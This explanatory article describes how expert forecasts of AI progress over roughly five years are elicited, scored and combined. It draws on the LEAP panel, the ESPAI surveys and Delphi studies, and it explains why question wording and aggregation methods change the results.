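# Five-Year Expert Forecasts of AI and Their Use in Setting Priorities

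## What is a five-year forecast of AI, and how can it be checked?

A five-year forecast of AI is a prediction about artificial intelligence that people can check roughly three to seven years later. Governments, AI companies and research funders collect these forecasts from experts because many of their decisions, such as whom to train and what to build, take years to produce benefits.

The deadline for one well-known five-year forecast has already passed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans. Quartz's *Will Nvidia kill the radiology stars* (2023) quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding that it might be ten.

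The five years in Hinton's forecast ended in 2021, but its wording makes it hard to grade. He called the outcome "completely obvious" but gave no probability. He also didn't say whether "better" meant better at finding one disease in one type of scan or better at everything a radiologist looks for. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, has since pointed out that Hinton combined a prediction about diagnosis with advice about training, and that only the prediction was within his expertise. Forecasting researchers now try to clear up problems like these before anyone answers the question.

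### Four things people call a forecast

Many of the examples below come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's methods and first results.

The simplest forecast is a probability that an event happens by a date. In 2025 the panellists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median estimate was 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

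Forecasters can give a range when the outcome is a quantity. LEAP's experts estimated the share of US work hours in 2030 in which people would use generative AI. Each gave a low, a middle and a high value, with a 25% chance that the truth would fall below the low value and a 25% chance that it would fall above the high one. The median answers were 9%, 18% and 28%, so quoting only the 18% would leave out how uncertain the experts were.

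Other forecasts give a date for a milestone. In spring 2026 the panel estimated when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This kind of forecast also gives a probability by a date, but the forecaster fixes the probability at 50% and supplies the year.

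A vision or scenario, by contrast, comes with no probability. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a remark that the institute collected in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The remark can't be checked, even though it has a number and a deadline, because "could" is compatible with any outcome. Scenarios can still be useful. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compare them to the contingencies of defence planners, who prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are.

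A predicted vote share for a scenario can be mistaken for the scenario's probability. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as closest to reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the two are different, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she'll win. The institute accepted the point and reworded the result.

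### Capability, use and impact

People also forecast different things, which accounts for a lot of the apparent disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when people use it widely in products and at work, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security.

LEAP includes questions about AI's capability, use and impact in 2030. On capability, panellists forecast the highest score that any AI model would reach by the start of 2031 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On use, they forecast the percentage of US ride-hailing trips that driverless vehicles would provide in 2030. On impact, they forecast how much the number of US white-collar jobs would change between January 2025 and 2030. The survey also covers inputs such as investment and electricity,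 which are easier to observe but don't directly measure what the resulting systems can do.

The time between the stages is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 might both be right. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026) makes a similar distinction about Hinton's forecast, crediting him on capability but faulting him on employment.

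Better capability forecasts wouldn't settle the disagreement about AI's economic effects either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced most of experts' disagreement to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive.

Capability is the target with the most developed measures. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve.

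An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

People often quote a model's time horizon without the success rate, which matters because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the measure, works mainly with software tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 recent models could finish tasks that take a person about one working week. They could not necessarily do a given week of someone's job. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on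 Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why five years

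The five-year horizon comes from the plans that forecasts feed into, not from anything about AI itself. A doctoral student who starts now will be looking for a job in about five years. Research grants often run for three to five years, multi-year budgets are hard to reopen halfway through, and a developer may need more than five years to get a power station approved and built. Hinton's advice fits this pattern because an American who graduated from medical school in 2016 and chose radiology would have finished training in about 2021, when the forecast came due.

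A one-year forecast mostly extends a trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The time horizon had doubled a little under twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

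Over five years, the choice of trend affects a forecast more than anything else. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 380-fold in five. One that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year and about 33,000-fold in five. If the horizon starts at a 40-hour week, the slower trend leads to tasks of nearly eight working years and the faster one to tasks of more than six hundred, though it is doubtful that the second figure means anything. A five-year forecaster has to judge whether the trend will last and, for questions of use or impact, how fast firms and regulators will react.

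The main problem with a thirty-year forecast is that planners can't wait that long to learn which experts to trust. In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work at a comparable cost. If the panellists do agree by then, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, rather than 50%, because the 2050 date assumes that agreement happens before 2100.

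Earlier surveys of AI researchers mostly used horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. Murphy and colleagues included nearer dates partly to see whether people who do well on short-run questions hold different views about the long run. It is still unclear whether skill at short-run questions carries over to long-run ones, but people can at least check a five-year forecast within a normal career.

### Who gets asked

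Most expert surveys before LEAP went to people who publish at the main AI research conferences. These researchers know the technology, but a question about 2030 may depend just as much on prices, law or company plans, so LEAP's organisers recruited more widely. Their first report covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Company staff may have seen systems that nobody outside has, but their employers have an interest in the answer. The economists study how technologies spread and affect wages and output. Most of the policy specialists come from think tanks and research institutes.

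The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical and economic questions. Most of them earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters needn't know much about AI. The case for asking them is that they have shown skill at turning evidence into probabilities, and few AI experts have a comparable record. A further 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

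### Settling and scoring a forecast

Resolving a forecast question means settling it by a stated rule once the outcome is known. For FrontierMath, LEAP's rule is to use the score from Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark. If Epoch AI publishes no credible result, the institute decides with help from at least three outside specialists. The rule also covers cases where the problems change or a model has seen the answers in training.

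These provisions are needed because a benchmark may not stay useful or unchanged for five years. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. METR has had the same problem with time horizons and has had to keep adding longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This changed the estimates for models that METR had already measured, so a forecaster needs to know which version will be used to check the forecast.

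Forecasters sometimes read the same question in opposing ways, which led Murphy and colleagues to drop one about AI in school lessons. For the question on work hours, panellists saw a baseline of 2%, but a later version of the same study implied about 4%. Their median forecast of 18% was nine times the baseline they saw, but is little more than four times the revised figure.

Once a yes-or-no question has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who said 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

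Because the error is squared, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 60% but says 90% to look bold expects a score of 0.33 instead of 0.24. For ranges, LEAP uses a rule with the same property. It penalises a low estimate (the 25th percentile) three times as heavily, per unit of error, for being above the truth as for being below it.

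Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen. For ranges like those on work hours, about half of the outcomes should fall between the low and the high value. A forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. If 30% of the events in some set happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster who gives some of the same events 90% and the rest 10%, and is equally well calibrated, gets a better score of 0.09.

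A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration, because events that deserve a 10% probability happen one time in ten. If the events a forecaster rates at 70% happen only 60% of the time, it takes about 84 resolved questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, assuming the outcomes are independent. Most outcomes for AI in 2030 are not independent, because they depend on the overall pace of progress. If progress is faster than expected, the mathematics scores, the time horizons and probably the work hours will all be higher than expected, and a forecaster who was wrong only about the pace will look wrong on dozens of questions.

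## How are experts' expectations elicited and combined?

The simplest way to find out what experts expect is to send many of them the same questionnaire. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey.

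### The one-off survey

The team wrote to every author it could reach who had published in the past year at six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal), around 20,000 people in all. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15%. Because the sample comes from publication lists, anyone can check who qualified, and the organisers can't favour experts they agree with. But this method leaves out company engineers who don't publish and nearly all economists and lawyers.

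The survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so that people with strong views about AI risk wouldn't be the main ones to reply. Before the survey launched, test respondents took it while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant.

Each ESPAI respondent gets a random selection of questions, because the full survey has far more than anyone would answer in 15 minutes. In 2023, each respondent forecast four of 39 tasks, which produced about 250 answers per task. Larger groups answered two broader questions. In one, 1,714 people forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). In the other, 774 people forecast when every occupation could be fully automated, which it calls "full automation of labour" (FAOL).

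Half of the respondents got fixed-year questions, such as how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got fixed-probability questions, such as how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two formats ought to lead to the same forecast, but the fixed-year format reliably produces later dates. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

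To combine the two, they first fit a curve to each person's three answers to show the probability rising over time. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, and choose the curve closest to the three answers. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40 (the median answers in the fixed-year format). A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers. The curve that matches her 10-year and 40-year answers gives 24% at 20 years, compared with her answer of 30%. It also gives about 4% at five years, which she wasn't asked about.

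Inferring near-term probabilities from answers about later dates is a weakness in five-year forecasts. ESPAI's combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, only four years after the survey, yet half of the respondents included in it had answered no question about any date before 2033. Murphy and colleagues point out that this kind of inference depends on the assumed shape of the probability curve and generally does not allow for sudden jumps.

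ESPAI's answers are also hard to score. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year "if they chose to", and outsiders can't easily observe what a lab could have done. Respondents get the same payment however accurate they turn out to be. And because each survey draws a new set of respondents, a shift between two surveys might come from different people answering as well as from people changing their minds. (Grace and colleagues looked for one such effect, from the move to six venues in 2023, and found nothing notable.)

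The method's strength is that it reaches thousands of researchers, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of who counts as an expert. Its questions have been nearly identical since 2016.

### The Delphi method

ESPAI respondents answer without seeing each other's answers and can't revise their own afterwards. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the mid-20th century to explore future technologies, has experts fill in a questionnaire, read a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The experts stay anonymous to each other, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague or defend an earlier answer in public. The organisers stop after a set number of rounds, or when the answers meet some test of consensus or stop changing.

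In *Computational pathology in 2030*, Berbís, McClintock and colleagues (2023) used the method to forecast AI's role in pathology, the specialty that diagnoses disease from tissue samples. They invited 39 people with a relevant degree and at least one recent paper on AI in pathology, and 24 completed all three rounds.

In December 2020 the panellists wrote free-text answers to 12 open questions, which two of the researchers condensed into 180 statements. In January 2021 the panellists rated every statement on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted a statement as reaching consensus if the middle half of its ratings spanned no more than one point, and 48 statements met this criterion. In the last round, each panellist could change her ratings of the other 132 statements after seeing them next to the group's median and spread. Another 93 statements then reached consensus, for a total of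 141.

Those 93 are hard to interpret because the feedback contained numbers but no arguments. An expert who learns that most of her colleagues disagree with her has some reason to move towards them, since they may know something she doesn't. She might also move because she's tired of the questionnaire or dislikes being the outlier, and her new rating would look the same. Organisers who send back the panel's reasons along with its ratings at least give experts arguments to evaluate.

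No one could calculate a Brier score from the panel's results. The panel strongly agreed, for example, that AI would increase diagnostic accuracy by 2030, but "strongly agree" isn't a probability, and the statement doesn't specify how large the increase would be or which laboratories it covers. The panellists had all published on AI in pathology, which gave them first-hand knowledge but may also have made them too optimistic about it.

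However, a Delphi study can ask for probabilities over a fixed period. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* summarises one in which 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk over five years. According to MIT Sloan, they considered two scenarios for 2025 to 2030, one in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and another in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A bad hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage, so two experts who gave the same probability may have had very different events in mind.

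Some organisers use a policy Delphi, a variant from 1970, to bring out the full range of opinion on questions with no single right answer, rather than to reach consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one in 2024 on the future of European AI rules, asking separately how likely and how desirable various developments were. Panellists thought some of the policies they wanted most, such as a greater role for citizens, were less likely to happen. Asking both questions makes it easier to notice when an expert's forecast is influenced by what they want.

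It is difficult to keep the same people on a panel across rounds. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people and got 22 answers in the first round and 19 in the second, with only 12 people answering both. They deliberately let new people join, but an ordinary Delphi study can't do that without undermining the purpose of the feedback, which is to let people reconsider their earlier answers. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites dropout rates above 90% in some studies. If the people who leave are mostly those who disagree with the majority, the panel will appear to converge even if nobody has changed their mind.

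Studies also define consensus differently. Suppose half of a panel rates a statement 3 on a five-point scale and the other half rates it 4. The middle half of the ratings spans one point, so the statement would pass the test that Berbís and colleagues used. It would fail the test that Ojanen and colleagues used, which required at least 60% of panellists to be on the same side of the scale for even a low level of consensus. *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than a hundred policy Delphi exercises, identifies 14 crucial decisions of this sort that organisers must make.

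This makes it hard to combine the results of separate Delphi studies. The studies also cover AI unevenly. Ojanen and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Alon and colleagues, argue that very few Delphi studies, if any, have examined specific governance measures such as transparency rules. Most of the studies they found deal with a single sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing.

Researchers have also begun to try language models as panellists, which removes the need to recruit human experts. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes one trial on the future of generative AI, but does not claim that the models have the expertise of human specialists.

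### The repeated panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, LEAP, in which the same people take part for years and answer new questions in each wave. The institute published the first results in November 2025, after three waves.

The organisers made separate lists of experts for each field. They looked for highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, prominent economists, staff at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at influential policy institutes. They started with about 1,800 names and extended the lists to about 4,000 when they needed more participants. Panellists could also recommend colleagues, who had to meet similar criteria.

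The people who joined differed somewhat from those invited. About 28% had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The organisers corrected for this by giving less weight to panellists from overrepresented groups and more to those from underrepresented groups. They also gave each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. The weighting made little difference to the results, which is mildly reassuring, but it can't correct for differences the organisers didn't measure, such as how much someone enjoys making predictions.

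Each wave has five or six questions, with background information, past data and the rule for settling the answer. For quantities, panellists give the low, middle and high values described in the previous section. These ranges show how confident each panellist is as well as how much panellists disagree, whereas best guesses alone would show only the disagreement.

Panellists also write a short rationale for each forecast. The rationales from the first three waves total 1.7 million words, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. They show whether two people who both forecast 20% have the same reasons, and sometimes show that a question did not work as intended. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

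Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. Accurate forecasts and good rationales can win extra prizes. Murphy and colleagues score forecasts with rules that reward honesty, but they acknowledge that if only the top few forecasters win a large prize, someone might do better by exaggerating, because a cautious forecast rarely comes first. For questions about 2030, nobody will know who deserves a prize until around 2031, and that delay must also weaken the incentive.

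When a question has no good data source, LEAP will wait until the forecast date, ask the panel to estimate what happened, and use the combined estimate as the answer. This makes more questions usable, but if the panelists all overlook the same thing, they could confirm their own forecast.

LEAP borrows a little from Delphi. In the first wave, panellists described in their own words what limits AI systems would still have in 2030, and the organisers turned the common answers into a forecasting question for the second. But LEAP has no round in which panellists revise their forecasts after seeing the group's. Instead, the organisers plan to repeat some questions once a year. The first repeat came in the eighth wave, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040. Since many of the same people answer each time, a change in the result is better evidence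 that experts have changed their minds than a change between two ESPAI surveys would be. But some panellists do leave, and the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third.

### Workshops, scenarios and backcasting

ESPAI, Delphi studies and LEAP all need someone to write the questions or statements, and that person might not think of the most important ones. Workshops can help. In a typical scenario workshop, participants list the forces that could affect their organisation and pick two that are both important and uncertain, such as how fast AI improves and how strictly governments regulate it. Each force can turn out high or low, which gives four combinations. The participants then describe the world under each combination and ask how their current plans would fare in it.

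Backcasting starts from a future that the participants want and works backwards. Suppose a health ministry wants every pathology laboratory to have a reliable AI second opinion by 2031. Hospitals would have to buy and install the systems in 2030, so regulators would have to approve them by 2029. Approval needs clinical trials in 2027 and 2028, and the trials need digitised tissue slides from many hospitals, so somebody has to start paying for scanners now. The ministry gets an ordered list of steps and can see which ones it is already late for.

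This exercise does not estimate how likely the wanted future is. The ministry could produce a sensible chain of steps towards something that has a 5% chance of happening. The European policy Delphi showed that experts may want a policy without expecting it, so it would be a mistake to read the output of a visioning workshop as their forecast. The chain is more useful as a source of forecasting questions that LEAP or a Delphi panel could answer, such as "Will a regulator approve such a system by the end of 2029?"

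Some projects ask experts to describe the future in essays. For Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), 301 technology experts answered at least one question, and nearly 200 of them wrote essays on how AI might change human traits and behaviour. Most respondents expected "deep and meaningful" or "dramatic" change within a decade. The essays fill 228 pages and contain many more ideas than a table of probabilities would, but it's unclear what evidence would prove the majority wrong.

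The evidence that workshops improve decisions is thin. Patel and Lim (2026) cite a study by Chermack and colleagues in which people at several firms perceived their organisation as more agile after scenario planning. These perceptions may be biased, because people who have just spent two days on an exercise may be inclined to think it helped.

### Turning many answers into one

The method used to combine experts' answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that some event happens by 2031 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%.

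The median is the middle answer, 10%. One careless or eccentric respondent can hardly affect it, but it also reflects almost nothing about the other answers. If the top two experts had said 11% and 12% instead of 30% and 80%, the median would still be 10%.

The mean of the probabilities is (2 + 5 + 10 + 30 + 80) / 5, or about 25%. Most of that comes from the expert who said 80%. Differences among very small probabilities barely affect the mean. If the most sceptical expert had said 0.1% instead of 2%, a probability twenty times lower, the mean would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

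Some statisticians prefer to average odds for this reason. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80% means odds of 4 and 10% means odds of 1/9. They usually take the geometric mean, which here means multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root. The result is about 0.18, which converts back to a probability of 15% when divided by 1.18.

An ordinary average of the odds is a bad idea. It gives odds of 0.92, or a probability of 48%, because the one expert with odds of 4 outweighs everyone else. If the organisers had asked for the chance that the event doesn't happen and averaged those odds, the implied chance of it happening would have been 6%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 15% chance of the event under either wording of the question.

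| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer is 0.1%, not 2% | Highest answer is 99%, not 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean of probabilities | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 9% | 26% |
| Ordinary mean of odds | 48% | 48% | 95% |

Even without the method that nobody should use, the same five experts' forecasts can be combined to give 10%, 15% or 25%. A funder who acts on any chance above 20% would act if given the mean but not if given the median.

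Using the mean forecast is never worse, on average, than picking one of the experts at random, and it's better whenever they disagree. This is because the average of the experts' Brier scores always equals the Brier score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. If the event happens, the five experts score 0.64 on average, while their mean forecast scores 0.56. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.15 and the mean forecast scores 0.06. The difference in both cases is the variance, 0.084.

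That doesn't make the mean better than the median, which would score 0.01 if the event didn't happen and 0.81 if it did. The mean can also be too close to 50%. Suppose two experts start at 50%, then see independent pieces of evidence that each raise the probability to 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would say about 84%, but the mean of the two forecasts is still 70%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives the same result. This is why some forecasters push a combined forecast further from 50%. Whether they should depends on how much evidence the experts share, which is probably a lot for AI experts who read the same papers and try the same models.

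Another problem with medians is that they may not add up to 100% when a question has several possible outcomes. Suppose three experts divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and their answers are 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%. LEAP generally reports medians, but it uses averages for questions like this so that the totals come to 100%.

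For quantities, Murphy and colleagues also calculate a pooled distribution by fitting a curve to each panellist's low, middle and high values and averaging the curves. This is the distribution you'd get by picking a panellist at random and then drawing an outcome from her curve. On a yes-or-no question, the equivalent would be the mean of the panellists' probabilities.

The pooled distribution is usually wider than the typical expert's range because it includes disagreement among experts as well as each expert's uncertainty. For the share of US work hours that will involve generative AI in 2030, the experts' median low and high values were 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The pooled distribution's variance is the average of the variances of the individual curves plus the variance of their means, so the analysts can calculate how much comes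 from each source. On this question, 53% of the variance came from individual experts' uncertainty and 47% from disagreement among them. The split was close to even across all of LEAP's questions of this type.

That breakdown helps someone decide whether to commission more research. Getting experts to compare evidence might narrow the range if they mostly disagree with each other, but it might not help much if each of them is unsure. Murphy and colleagues point out that the pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, because mixing the forecasts of well-calibrated people can produce a badly calibrated one.

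### What happened when someone reanalysed ESPAI

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 ESPAI answers to test how much the published results depended on how the analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and how they combined the curves.

The curves fitted respondents' answers less well than the published results suggested. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the milestone within 150 years, but the gamma curve that the analysts fitted to her answers gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. This is partly because the fitting method gave a gap of five percentage points the same weight everywhere, although going from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of opinion than going from 50% to 55%.

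He then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's answers, and the combined forecast barely changed. He also tried other standard families of curves and another measure of fit, with similar results. He finds this a little surprising, and suggests that the majority of acceptable fits may have outweighed the bad ones.

The method of combining the curves mattered much more. The original analysts had taken the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. For all six milestones he examined, the median was lower than the mean in early years and higher in late years.

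Five-year forecasts fall in the early part of the curve, where a minority of experts with high probabilities pulls up the mean. This also happens in the raw fixed-year answers, before any curve is fitted. Asked about the next ten years, experts gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a mean probability of 18% and a median of 10%, and full automation of labor (FAOL) a mean of 6% and a median of zero. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that experts on average see a small chance of full automation within a decade or that the typical expert sees none.

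Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of the odds because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero. Analysts can replace extreme answers with milder ones, but then the result depends heavily on where they set the limit. Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities doesn't work either. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

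His preferred version also merges the HLMI and FAOL questions. He argues that the two questions cover nearly the same thing, and that publishing two results lets people quote the one they like. He found seven later papers that reported either result, and six of them gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one.

| Question | Curve | How combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
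|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method. Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL. His own version, in the last row, changes three things, so the 26 years between 2047 and 2073 aren't all due to the median. Adding the FAOL answers probably accounts for much of the difference.

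Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose it partly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether you combine the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He is much more confident that analysts should show how far apart the experts are. Earlier charts of ESPAI's results had a narrow band around the average curve, which showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. A casual reader could easily mistake the band for the range of expert opinion, which is far wider. In Adamczewski's version, the median chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the experts put it below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

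## How much do the wording and the choice of experts change the answer?

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, by 2047. The 50% date for full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation, was 2116. This 69-year gap was narrower than in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

### Tasks and occupations

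Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. HLMI should therefore arrive at about the same time as FAOL, or later, but in all three surveys below, researchers expected HLMI more than 60 years before FAOL.

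| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance by | FAOL, 10% chance by | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

The organisers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee, considers several other explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

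The HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question didn't. Someone who expected a war or a collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL, but only if they thought such a disaster likely within a few decades. The former employee also doubts that most respondents read the questions that closely.

Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility when they saw the words "full automation of labor", and forecast when firms would actually replace everyone. If so, they expect firms to keep hiring people for more than 50 years after machines could do the same work better and for less money.

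Another possibility is that "task" makes people think of desk work, while "occupation" includes manual work. The survey has some evidence against this. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). If respondents had mainly been worried about robots' dexterity, they would probably have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing, and fewer jobs in computing and mathematics.

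The former employee's best guess is that people imagine a "task" as something narrow and well specified. The examples in the survey may have encouraged this. Before forecasting HLMI, many respondents considered a few items from a list of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Those who forecast FAOL first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and the hardest occupation they could think of. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks, so the FAOL group had harder examples in mind. This explanation is more plausible than the one about disruption because it works even if respondents didn't notice the small print. Anyone with the survey data could test it by checking whether people who drew easier tasks gave earlier dates for HLMI.

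The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks. Half of the FAOL group gave probabilities only for dates up to 2073, and their median answer for 2073 was 10%. Their probabilities for later dates come from fitted curves, which assume that full automation will happen eventually. The former employee reads 2116 as "maybe never".

The 10% dates matter more for planning over five years. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within four years and of FAOL within fourteen. A government that prepares for any major change with at least a 10% chance of happening within five years would therefore start work if it used the HLMI forecast, but not if it used the FAOL forecast.

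### Years and probabilities

ESPAI's two question formats also led to very different dates. In 2023, the fixed-year group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probability group put it 17 years away.

This gap also appears in the raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis, so curve fitting didn't create it. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years in the fixed-year format, but within five years in the fixed-probability format. For a 50% chance, the medians were 40 and 20 years, respectively.

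Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a separate survey, which they ran mostly in 2019. Their fixed-probability respondents gave timelines about 43% shorter. (The paper has "57% shorter", but a coefficient of −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years means multiplying by about 0.57.)

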